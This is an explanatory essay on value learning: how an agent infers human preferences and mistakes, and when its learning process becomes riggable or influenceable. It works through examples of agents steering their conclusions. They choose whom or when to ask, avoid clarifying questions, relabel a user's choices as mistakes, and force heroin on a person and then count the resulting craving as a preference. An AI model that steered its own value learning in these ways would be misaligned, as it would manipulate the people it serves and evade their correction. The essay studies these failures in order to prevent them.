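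Common sense does rule out the most absurd readings, and the theorem doesn't show that a modest list of assumptions must fail. (Armstrong said that he wanted to find a way around his result, not to abandon inverse reinforcement learning.) But the knife example doesn't rule out the perfectly rational reading, since someone who values exactly what they do also wanted the sandwich. Nor does it settle ordinary disagreements. A test that excludes only absurd readings would allow both "Alice likes donuts best" and "Alice likes the cafe best but gives in to temptation", and an agent that stands to gain from relabeling a choice needs only two plausible readings.

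Assumptions that seem obvious can also be false. One commenter in the same discussion proposed assuming that people are much better than chance at getting what they want. Another asked what would follow if human actions, for reasons nobody yet understands, were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An AI that relied on the first commenter's assumption might infer that people wanted that future.

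Asking Alice which choices she regrets can't settle which were mistakes, because speech is also behaviour, and a complete policy already includes everything she would say if asked. If she says she wishes she had gone to the cafe, it is sensible to trust her stated regret more than her choice of lunch, but that is another normative assumption. The assumption also needs refining, because people's accounts of themselves are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values, and that some participants in a study of decision-making changed their minds about what was rational after the experimenters argued with them.

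Brain data can help distinguish motives that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These motives involve different algorithms, so someone who could read her algorithm could tell which she had. But they would need to know which pattern in her brain stands for "probability of winning", and establishing that is a hard problem.

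An observer can understand a mechanism completely and still not know which of its choices are mistakes. Armstrong describes a machine whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then to press another. The machine may want to press the first button and be coerced after the switch is flipped, it may want to press the second and be free only then, or the switch may change what it wants. A commenter objected that for a living creature one could check whether the switch damages it. This would be useful evidence, provided one assumes that a damaged creature's choices are the mistaken ones.

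### Learning the mistakes from data

If nobody can write down the right mistake model, perhaps a machine can learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, while accepting that it is impossible without further assumptions. They simulated twelve people walking through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six were an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two people who were overconfident or underconfident about where their steps would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. The mistake model was a neural network that predicted a person's moves from a grid and a reward function.

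Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar grids. This does not rule out the anti-rational reading, so they tried adding each of two further assumptions. For the first, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, and it learned the mistake model from those. For the second, they gave it no rewards but started with a network that imitated an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also tested how well each method predicted moves on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

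| Method | Share of maximum reward, average over 12 simulated people | Moves of the optimal person predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the mistake model from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

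The learner that started from scratch made the best predictions but learned almost nothing about what people wanted, so choosing between these methods by their predictions would have meant picking the worst one. It earned the same 2.6% for all twelve simulated people, which may mean that the network used the mistake model to account for their behaviour and left the rewards unchanged.

With a suitable assumption, learning a mistake model beat using a fixed one in the same network. Shah and colleagues still judged their findings mixed, because the network planned imprecisely. An exact planner that assumed optimality earned at least 96% for five of the six noise-free people, but less than 9% for two of the noisy ones. The experiment is seven years old, and better networks may have reduced the loss from imprecise planning, but they would still need an assumption about how rational the person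 is. The experiment also tested only simple, constant biases in simulated people.

### How much a nearly correct mistake model recovers

No mistake model will be exactly right. A complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and decision science, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The practical question is whether a small error in the mistake model causes only a small error in the inferred values, which *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also examines. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inference fails. Earlier work they review found that a wrong model can cause large errors, which shrink as the model improves, and that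 a wrong assumption about which options the person had can be catastrophic.

An observer with a correct model of someone's mistakes can even learn about her values from her errors. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of someone near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she values more, so an observer learns nothing about her values from her caution. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more. Her choice helps a learner that knows she is an optimist, but could mislead one that assumes she is rational.

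Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices over time. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe an estimate that reproduces any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This is much like the reading on which people value exactly what they do. But the estimate mixes what an action is worth now with what it leads to later, so it can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. Researchers can determine the rewards up to a constant by observing someone in two sufficiently different environments. This assumes a known form of rationality, so it does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Rawat and Rust also report that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits,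 so a learner does not always have to resolve the ambiguity.

A learner can relax the assumption that people choose rationally, but it then learns less about what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still finding out what she likes. If the learner knows only that her average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best by copying her previous choice, but no method can guarantee that it also learns how much better that action is than the rest. If she settles into Boltzmann-rational choice with a known β, the learner can estimate these differences from how often she chooses each option. The learner sees only her actions in both cases, so the extra information comes from the stronger assumption about her mistakes.

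*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 40% of the time, and a biased diner remembers half of the bad meals as good. She remembers 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the meals as good, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased diner at a restaurant where 70% of the meals are good. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can't tell such users apart, however many choices it sees, and in their simulations trained classifiers did no better than chance. An agent might instead experiment on the person.

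They had more success with confirmation bias, where the surer the user is, the more heavily she discounts failures. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user abandons it and a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types well. Biechy and colleagues consider this far too disruptive for real use, and would prohibit made-up outcomes altogether. The method also requires models of the biased and unbiased user to be specified in advance, and it can fail for a fixed bias like the diner's. Experiments help a learner that knows only part of a person's policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's agent already knows how she would respond to every experiment. Also, anyone who tasted the meals could check the diner's judgement, but Alice's choice of lunch may have no independent standard to check it against.

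### Options without a motive

Underdetermination allows an agent to reach different readings of the same choices, but it doesn't give the agent a motive to favour one. If a learner has fixed prior probabilities for every pair, those probabilities and the evidence determine its conclusion. When it settles on an absurd reading, the cause is a bad prior chosen by its designers, not self-interest. Its errors could just as well make its task harder, as the anti-rational reading would if it committed an assistant to thwarting a determined person. For a learner to drift systematically towards values that are easy to satisfy, it must also be able to influence the reading and gain from the easier one.

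## When can an agent steer what it learns about a person's values?

A value learner usually has to act while it is still learning, so it needs provisional values, and these affect how it learns the rest. It can also predict people's answers. If it expects its programmer to say no, it may not ask, or may ask in a way that is more likely to get a yes. In 2015, Armstrong called this motivated value selection and listed some ways an agent could do it. The agent could choose whom to ask and when, or pose hypothetical cases that tend to produce the answer its provisional values favour. In one version of the trolley problem, for instance, someone diverts a train so that it kills one person, and in another they push a person in front of it. The versions are formally similar but people react to them differently, so an agent that has to generalise from simple cases could pick the version that better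 fits its provisional values.

### Cake or death

Armstrong's test case comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent doesn't know whether it is right to bake people cakes or to kill them, and assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask for clarification first. Each cake is worth 1 if baking is right, and each death is worth 1 if killing is right.

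If the agent scores its future actions by its current values, it will not ask, for the same reason that Ana's assistant avoided asking about the visits. By those values, three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while asking is worth 1 on average. The fix is to score each outcome by the values the agent will hold when that outcome occurs. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

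But the remedy also lets the agent gain by steering. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its weights stay at 0.5 each despite what it knows, and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would give something up to hear "cake".

An agent can't gain by steering what it learns about a fact, because the probability it expects to assign after looking must equal the probability it assigns now. Armstrong proposed a matching rule for values, which he called "conservation of expected ethics". It requires that no action available to the agent change the expected probability that a given set of values is correct.

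### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues later built a general theory around this idea. Their agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each one. A history, h, is the complete record of these actions and observations. A learning process is a rule that gives every candidate reward function R a probability for each complete history, written P(R | h). This definition is loose enough to include both "ask the programmer" and "use whatever reward function the agent has written down".

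The agent chooses a policy π to maximise the reward it expects from the function it will have learned by the end:

V(π) = sum over all h of P(h | π) × [sum over all R of P(R | h) × R(h)]

The agent's nominal value, V, depends on the history h in two ways. R(h) is the history's score under a reward function R, and P(R | h) is the weight given to that function. The agent's actions affect h, so it can raise V either by bringing about better outcomes or by increasing the probability of a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

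To detect the second kind of gain, Armstrong and colleagues look at the average reward function that a policy leads to:

E(π) = sum over all h of P(h | π) × [sum over all R of P(R | h) × R]

Here R is the reward function itself, not its score, so the result is a mix of reward functions, such as three parts of one to one part of another. A learning process is unriggable if every policy leads to the same mix, from any point in the interaction onwards. Otherwise, it is riggable.

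Uninfluenceable is a stronger property. Let an environment μ be a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent did. A process is uninfluenceable if a fixed rule η assigns reward functions to environments, and the agent's uncertainty about R comes only from that rule and its uncertainty about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ, η) × P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can change what it finds out about μ, but not μ itself. An agent can't shift its own expected belief about a fixed fact by choosing how to investigate it, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

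### Which parent to ask

A child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor can illustrate all three properties. The child can ask one parent, and the learning process is always to want the career that parent names. Rewards come more easily to a banker, so the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1. Armstrong and colleagues change only what the child believes about the parents.

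| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

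If the parents agree on the right career, the answer is a fact about the family, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. If they disagree and the child knows what each would say, it chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother and gets a reward of 10.

When the parents' answers are independent, the child can't push the odds towards banker, so the process is unriggable. But no fixed fact about the family determines what the child learns. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child will be certain of banker if it asks the mother and of doctor if it asks the father, and no rule that assigns one answer to this family can produce both results. In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey tentatively explained the difference in terms of treatment effects. Switching parents changes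 the outcome in half of all such families, so the process is influenceable, but the changes towards banker and towards doctor cancel out on average, so it is unriggable.

Whether a process is riggable therefore depends on the agent's beliefs as well as the rule its designers wrote, so a designer can't tell from the rule alone.

### Which day to ask Ana

The choice of when to ask about a possible mistake works like the choice of parent. Suppose Ana's assistant has to accept whatever she says about her visits the first time it asks. On Sunday afternoon, while she is still with her mother, she would say "I wanted to go". On Friday evening, with the journey ahead of her, she would say "it was only guilt". If the assistant knows this, the learning process is riggable, because the assistant can determine the label by choosing the day. If it asks on Sunday, the visits count as a preference, which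 it can satisfy with probability 0.3. If it asks on Friday, they count as a mistake, and it can satisfy Ana's supposed wish for rest with probability 0.95, so it asks on Friday. It doesn't lie to her or misreport her answer, and anyone reading a log of the conversation would see only a reasonable question and an honest reply.

The process could also be unriggable by coincidence. Suppose the assistant assigns a 0.7 chance to Ana saying "I wanted to go" on both days, a 0.1 chance to her saying "guilt" on both, and a 0.1 chance to each of the two mixed patterns. The chance of "I wanted to go" is then 0.8 on either day, so the assistant has no reason to prefer Friday. But suppose it reads her messages and learns that when her answers differ, she always says "guilt" on Friday. The chance of "I wanted to go" is now 0.9 on Sunday and 0.7 on Friday. The assistant's nominal value is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1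 × 0.95 = 0.365 if it asks on Sunday, and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.495 if it asks on Friday.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* makes this point with a robot that finds a parent's diary. A process that is unriggable but influenceable depends on an exact balance of probabilities, and almost any new information about the people involved will upset that balance. An uninfluenceable process doesn't have this weakness. If Ana's answers on both days came from one settled view, her messages would change the assistant's expectations for Sunday and Friday equally. So if a test finds no steering in a new assistant, that result may not hold once the assistant knows its user well.

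### Agents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example on a 4-by-3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 under the banker function, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function. Each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. An agent that has asked neither parent gives the two functions equal probability. They trained the agents by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

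They took the mother's answer as correct and compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent. The counterfactual agent's target is what the mother would say if the agent went straight to her, regardless of what it actually does.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's best plan | Its nominal value | Its true value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
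| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, equally likely to be either | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent asks a pointless question. It knows what she will say, but its learning process treats banker as certain only after she has said it. The agent therefore takes five turns to visit the mother and return to the money, while the counterfactual agent reaches the money in one.

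When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking either of them. As long as it has asked nobody, the banker function keeps half the weight, so the agent values taking the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asked the father, it could expect only 0.7. It therefore takes the money, which scores −0.1 by the correct standard. Like the cake-or-death agent, it stays uncertain because the answer would commit it to something less rewarding. An assistant that expected Ana to say that the visits mattered to her could similarly put off asking her for as long as that suited it.

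When the parents answer independently, the standard agent can't favour banker, the easier career, by choosing whom to ask. It asks the father because he is nearer, which saves two turns and raises its nominal value from 5.0 to 5.2. But half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the agent then pursues the wrong career and gets −0.3. Its true value falls to 2.45, about half of what it could have got by asking the mother. This loss comes entirely from the agent's freedom to choose the nearer source.

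These experiments illustrate the theory but are not evidence about deployed systems. Armstrong and colleagues wrote the learning process by hand, the agent has only 36 states (twelve squares times three states of belief), and anyone can check the best plans with a little arithmetic. Beyond that, the training runs show only that ordinary trial-and-error learning finds these plans, including the bad ones.

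### Losses under every candidate reward function

The pointless trip to the mother costs four extra turns, so it is worse than going straight to the money under both reward functions. In an even simpler case from Armstrong and colleagues, the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother costs 1 under both functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet asking him would have been better under either function taken alone.

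They call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this if, at some point, another policy is guaranteed to give a better result under every reward function the agent might learn. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process that maximises its nominal value never does this. Their result for riggable processes is more limited. It states that a process is riggable exactly when some affine map of its reward functions would make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. An affine map replaces each reward function with another and preserves weighted averages, so a half-and-half mix of two functions becomes a half-and-half mix of their replacements.

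The proof builds a suitable map. For the child whose parents are known to disagree, it gives these rewards:

| | Child asks the mother | Child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the banker function | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement for the doctor function | −1 | 0 |

Asking the father scores 1 more than asking the mother in both rows. But the child asks the mother, because it then learns the function in the top row and scores 1, whereas if it asked the father it would learn the function in the bottom row and score 0. The same construction works whenever two actions lead to different average reward functions, which is the definition of riggable.

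The theorem shows that a riggable process doesn't prevent an agent from sacrificing value, but whether the agent does so depends on the rewards. With the original rewards, the child lost nothing by asking the mother.

An agent can also steer after it has acted. The second part of *Reward function learning* describes a household robot that is unsure whether its task is cooking or washing. A lever in another room determines which it is. The robot does best by cooking two pizzas and then walking over to set the lever to "cooking". The walk slows it down under either task, and its only benefit is that the cooking now counts as doing its task. Ana's assistant could do something similar by arranging a restful weekend and then, on a Friday, asking whether she had only ever visited out of guilt.

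### Why unriggable is not enough

An unriggable process removes the incentive to bias the result but leaves the incentive to learn. Ana's assistant can no longer move the average of w, the weight on her valuing the visits, away from 0.8. It can still learn, which spreads w out around that average and raises its expected score from 0.24 to at most 0.43. Spreading w out never lowers the expected score, because the curve of the best expected score at each w follows the highest of several straight lines, one for each plan.

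But w can spread out without anyone learning anything. Suppose the assistant can settle the question with a random draw that comes up "values the visits" with probability 0.8 and "mistakes" with probability 0.2, and must then treat the result as the truth about Ana. The average stays at 0.8 and the nominal value is 0.43, the same as if it had asked her. But by its original weights, acting on the draw is worth only 0.23, slightly less than neither asking nor drawing. If asking Ana takes any time or effort, the assistant prefers the draw.

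*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes a similar case in which an agent can either wait for a human to confirm its reward function or pick one at random, with even odds in both cases. The learning process is uninfluenceable if it accepts only the human's answer, but not if it also accepts the random pick.

An unriggable process can even let an agent reverse its goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and normally its goal is to win with the pieces it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals but not the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. "White should win" has probability one half whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

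A value learner could steer what it learns by treating whatever a person asks for as a mistake. Suppose Ana is equally likely to ask for a visit or for rest this weekend, and whichever she asks for will be harder to arrange. If an assistant could decide in advance to conclude that Ana wants the option she didn't ask for, it would always get the easier task. It would still conclude that she wanted a visit half the time, so a check of whether its conclusions favored one option on average would not reveal the problem.

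Armstrong had found a version of this gap in 2015. He changed the cake-or-death problem so that the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is which. It will find out before it acts, so without asking about its values it can plan to make three of the easy thing and expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source then offers to tell it that the moral option is the hard one, the agent would rather not listen, because it would then make one of the hard thing and get only 1. Listening leaves the probability of "cake is right" at one half, so conservation of expected ethics holds, but the probability of "cake is right" given that cake is easy falls from one half to zero.

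Armstrong's solution was to require that no action change the expected probability of any set of values, given any fact. This would also stop the chess agent, since the swap changes its values given that the coin lands heads. The requirement comes close to the later idea of an uninfluenceable process, which *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes as unriggable in all background information about the universe. Armstrong did not know how to design an agent that met the requirement, and he warned that the requirement might be too strong to be useful.

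Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, so agents with the two processes would behave alike. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the robot's career and possesses whichever parent the robot asks. The robot sees the same answers with the same probabilities as it would from two independent parents, but it is now learning a fixed fact, the ghost's opinion.

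This equivalence guarantees only that the child acts as though it were learning some fact, which need not be a fact about anyone's values. For the two independent parents, Armstrong and colleagues give a construction that doesn't need a ghost. When both parents would say "banker", it assigns the child one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. When the parents disagree, it assigns an equal mix of the two functions. These assigned functions average out correctly over what the child can observe, but neither parent holds them.

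### What an uninfluenceable process can still get wrong

An uninfluenceable learning process removes the gain from steering, but it can still teach an agent the wrong thing. *Reward function learning* gives several examples of such processes: one that never learns anything, "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite", and "ask the infant", if the infant's answer is random but fixed in advance. An assistant that treated all of Ana's visits as mistakes, whatever she said or did, would also pass the test, even if its mistake model were wrong.

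A careful procedure can be easier to steer than a crude one. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI must find out whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it immediately asks a guard at random and takes the answer as the truth, it is learning a fixed fact, though perhaps not a useful one. It seems more sensible to work out which guard is truthful and, once sure, do as that guard says, but this plan is riggable. If the AI is almost sure that the red guard is truthful and will say "cake", and death would be easier, it can stop investigating just before it becomes certain. A powerful enough AI could force the guard to give the other answer.

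A rule about mistakes could fail in the same way. Designers might reasonably tell Ana's assistant to accept her account of the visits only once it is sure she is rested and under no pressure. If it expects her to say she wanted to go, it can always find another reason to doubt she is rested.

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* raised a broader objection, using the example of an agent that is certain, whatever happens, that its reward is the amount its human teacher smiles. Nothing can change which reward function the agent holds, so the process is unriggable, yet the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling. The commenter concluded that this line of mathematics was probably a dead end unless the model separated the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. The example does show that an agent with an uninfluenceable reward function can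 still manipulate the person. It is a weaker objection to using the property to study relabelling, because an agent that can't affect its account of a person's values gains nothing by calling her choices mistakes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a formal model in which a person's reward function depends on their cognitive state, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change that state. In this setting, existing alignment techniques may systematically give an AI an incentive to influence people in questionable ways.

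A small change in what an agent can do may be enough to make its learning process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward by letting authorised users into the private part of a forum, and it counts users as authorised if they know the password. While the bot can send only one fixed message, a correct password is evidence of whether the user is authorised. Once it can send any message, it can tell users the password and then ask them for it. The designers have not changed the rule linking passwords to authorisation, but the bot can now create the evidence it is supposed to check.

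In practice, most processes that learn from people are riggable to some degree. *Reward function learning* points out that an agent's actions generally affect the feedback it gets, and suggests that designers might accept a little rigging in return for other good qualities. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a drawback because they also see the chance to correct a bad reward function as a main advantage of keeping people involved. To make Ana's assistant uninfluenceable, its designers would have to decide before it started which of her statements counted, and on which days. She could not change that later by telling the assistant it had misunderstood her.

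## Does the problem disappear if the person's values are treated as a fixed fact?

People who propose value learning usually want the agent to treat a person's values as settled before it arrives, and to take everything she says or does as evidence about them. Suppose people teach an agent by pressing a button whenever it does something right. An agent that takes "right" to mean "followed by a press" gains by pressing the button itself. But if it takes a press as evidence of some hidden fact, and knows that it can also cause presses, it learns nothing about that fact by pressing the button itself.

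### A game in which only the person knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) turns this idea into a game between a human and a robot. A random draw sets the starting state of the world and a parameter θ, which determines the human's reward function and never changes. Only the human sees θ. On each turn they both act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world and a_H and a_R are their actions. The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, and only its knowledge of that reward changes. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to help her get coffee rather than to want coffee for itself.

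A robot in this game gains nothing by relabelling, because its reward depends on θ, not on its beliefs about θ. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this design direct learning. It argues that, under certain assumptions, the only incentive such an agent can have regarding the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. The learning process is also uninfluenceable in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues.

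The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a human who considers only her own output makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot will then probably make 90 more paperclips, worth 46.8, rather than 50 of each, worth 50. If they both understand one of each to mean "I value them about equally", she should give up the 0.04 and make one of each.

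Her choice has this meaning only if the robot expects her to teach. If it expects teaching and she simply makes what she likes best, it will take her two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference and make the wrong things. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy, because the policy determines how likely the action was under each θ. So the game needs a mistake model, which a fixed θ doesn't supply. The original version assumes that the human is rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes that assumption, but the robot still has to assume something about how her actions depend on θ.

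### Why it doesn't pay to tamper with the evidence

In the comments on Armstrong's post about the game, Christiano argued that even a bad mistake model wouldn't cause manipulation. Suppose the designers wrongly assume that people are perfectly reliable, so anyone who says they like death must really like it. The AI could easily make someone say this and then easily provide death. If the AI knows it would be causing the statement, it won't count the statement as evidence. If it doesn't know, it has no reason to try, and Christiano could not find a case in between.

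In Taylor's example, an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't, and going without is worth 0. Whether or not the AI gives her heroin, she then says whether she likes it, and the AI assumes that she is right 80% of the time. Giving her heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the AI doesn't. Giving it to her wouldn't help the AI learn either, since it expects her answer to be equally reliable in both cases. Its estimate would still average 40% after her answer, because there is a 44% chance that she says she likes heroin, which would raise the estimate to about 73%, and a 56% chance that she says she doesn't, which would lower it to about 14%.

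Now suppose that anyone who receives heroin says they like it, and that the AI knows this but still interprets the answer by the 80% rule. It then expects to end up 73% sure that she likes heroin. The AI scores its action by that later belief, so giving her the drug is worth 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3, and the AI gives it to her. This AI predicts people with one model and interprets them with another that contradicts it. Taylor said that, as far as she knew, nobody had advocated such a design. Christiano added that the usual design has a single model, in which values help to cause behaviour.

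Armstrong denied that he was describing this design. He then built a model in which the AI holds one consistent view of the person, treats her values as a historical fact that it can't change, and still does something terrible.

### The heroin model

The AI can either force heroin on a person or leave her alone. She then responds in one of five ways: she strongly seeks heroin, moderately seeks it, is indifferent, moderately avoids it, or strongly avoids it. Her response has a negligible effect on how well off she is, but it reveals what she wants. She will strongly seek more heroin if the AI forces it on her and moderately avoid it if the AI leaves her alone.

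The AI considers five simple reward functions, one for each response. It also considers 20 conditional ones, on which she has one attitude to heroin if the AI has forced it on her and another if it hasn't. Four of the 25 matter most here:

| What she might value | Reward if the AI forces heroin on her | Reward if it leaves her alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly wants to avoid heroin | −2 | 2 |
| Mildly wants to avoid heroin | −1 | 1 |
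| Strongly wants heroin | 2 | −2 |
| Strongly wants heroin if forced to take it, otherwise mildly wants to avoid it | 2 | 1 |

Under the mistake model, she is perfectly rational, so her response always matches her reward function. The prior is sensible because it favours simple functions over conditional ones and reflects the designers' having given the AI a vague idea that people think heroin is bad. The prior assigns a probability of 0.45 to each of the first two rows and 0.1 to everything else. Even if the whole 0.1 went to "strongly wants heroin", leaving her alone would be worth 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.15, and forcing the drug on her would be worth −1.15. The remaining functions are on average less favourable to heroin than that, so leaving her alone is worth more than 1.15, and the AI does so.

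Then, before it acts, the AI learns how people behave, so it knows how she would respond to each of its options. A rational person would respond in both these ways only if she had the conditional values in the last row, so the AI becomes certain that she has them. Forcing heroin on her is now worth 2 and leaving her alone is worth 1, so the AI forces heroin on her.

The AI was safer when it knew less about her behaviour, because it then relied on the designers' hint about heroin. Once it had accurate knowledge of her behaviour, it no longer followed the hint. It assumes she is rational, so it has to interpret every fact about her behaviour as a fact about her values. It therefore interprets the craving that heroin causes as a preference for heroin, conditional on having taken it. An AI that understood human psychology better but made the same assumption would find more of these conditional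 preferences.

In Armstrong's corrected mistake model, forced heroin overrides her values, so she will seek more regardless of what she wants. The AI therefore learns nothing about her values from her craving after the injection. Her avoidance of heroin without the injection is still evidence, and it leaves only functions on which she mildly wants to avoid heroin when nobody has forced it on her. The simple version of this preference had a prior of 0.45, and the conditional versions have a combined prior of at most 0.1, so the AI is at least 82% sure of the simple one. Leaving her alone is worth 1, and forcing the drug on her is worth at most −0.45.

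The AI can't learn which mistake model is right by watching her for longer, because both fit everything she does. An AI that started by giving both models equal weight would do better here. It would favour the corrected model by at least 4.5 to 1, because her behaviour has a probability of at least 0.45 under that model and at most 0.1 under the other. But that advantage comes from the hint that heroin is bad. If the designers had hinted that everyone loves heroin, the same calculation would favour a model in which the lack of heroin overrides people's values and makes them avoid it.

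Christiano's argument still holds in a narrow sense, because the AI never tries to change its own beliefs and it believes it is giving her what she has always wanted. But it knows exactly what the injection will do to her and still counts the result as a preference, which is the kind of case Christiano had not found.

In Ana's case, the assistant wrongly treated a real preference as a mistake. The heroin AI makes the opposite error, because it treats behaviour that it caused by force as a preference. To correct this error, the designers have to let the AI conclude that "she seeks heroin, but that isn't what she wants". An AI that can call choices mistakes in this way can also dismiss Ana's visits by concluding that "she visits her mother, but that isn't what she wants".

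Armstrong's other examples are weaker. He argues that if someone points a gun at a person and orders her to say she is perfectly happy, a learner that assumes she is rational will conclude that she enjoys being threatened. But a rational person at gunpoint says whatever she is told to say, so the learner would go wrong only if it assumed she was truthful. The same applies to his suggestion that an AI could offer an addict more heroin for confirming that some convenient reward function is hers. A learner that took her for a rational addict would expect her to say yes whatever her reward function was. The original model doesn't have this flaw, since nobody bribes or threatens the person into seeking heroin.

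### Overriding as an extreme kind of irrationality

Armstrong at first gave the AI a separate yes-or-no marker for whether it had overridden a person's preferences. He later found he could drop the marker, because a model of the person's mistakes and a reward function together already contained that information. In his revised example, an AI can secretly inject someone with heroin. She chooses more heroin if it does and a huge feast if it doesn't.

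He considers three reward functions. Pleasure gives heroin 1 and the feast 1/3. Enjoyment, which is pleasure that people would commonly endorse as genuine, gives the feast 1/2 and heroin 0. The "twisted" function follows pleasure after an injection and enjoyment otherwise. There are also two mistake models. On one she is always rational, and on the other she is rational unless injected, after which she chooses heroin regardless of her values. Three of the six combinations reproduce her behaviour:

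| Compatible pair | Reward if the AI injects her | Reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always rational, twisted values | 1 | 1/2 |
| Injection takes over her choices, twisted values | 1 | 1/2 |
| Injection takes over her choices, enjoyment | 0 | 1/2 |

An AI that accepts either of the first two pairs injects her, and one that accepts the third does not. If the AI could choose among the three pairs by expected score, it would choose twisted values, for an expected score of 1 instead of 1/2. This is relabelling in the other direction, from "was a mistake" to "shows what she wants".

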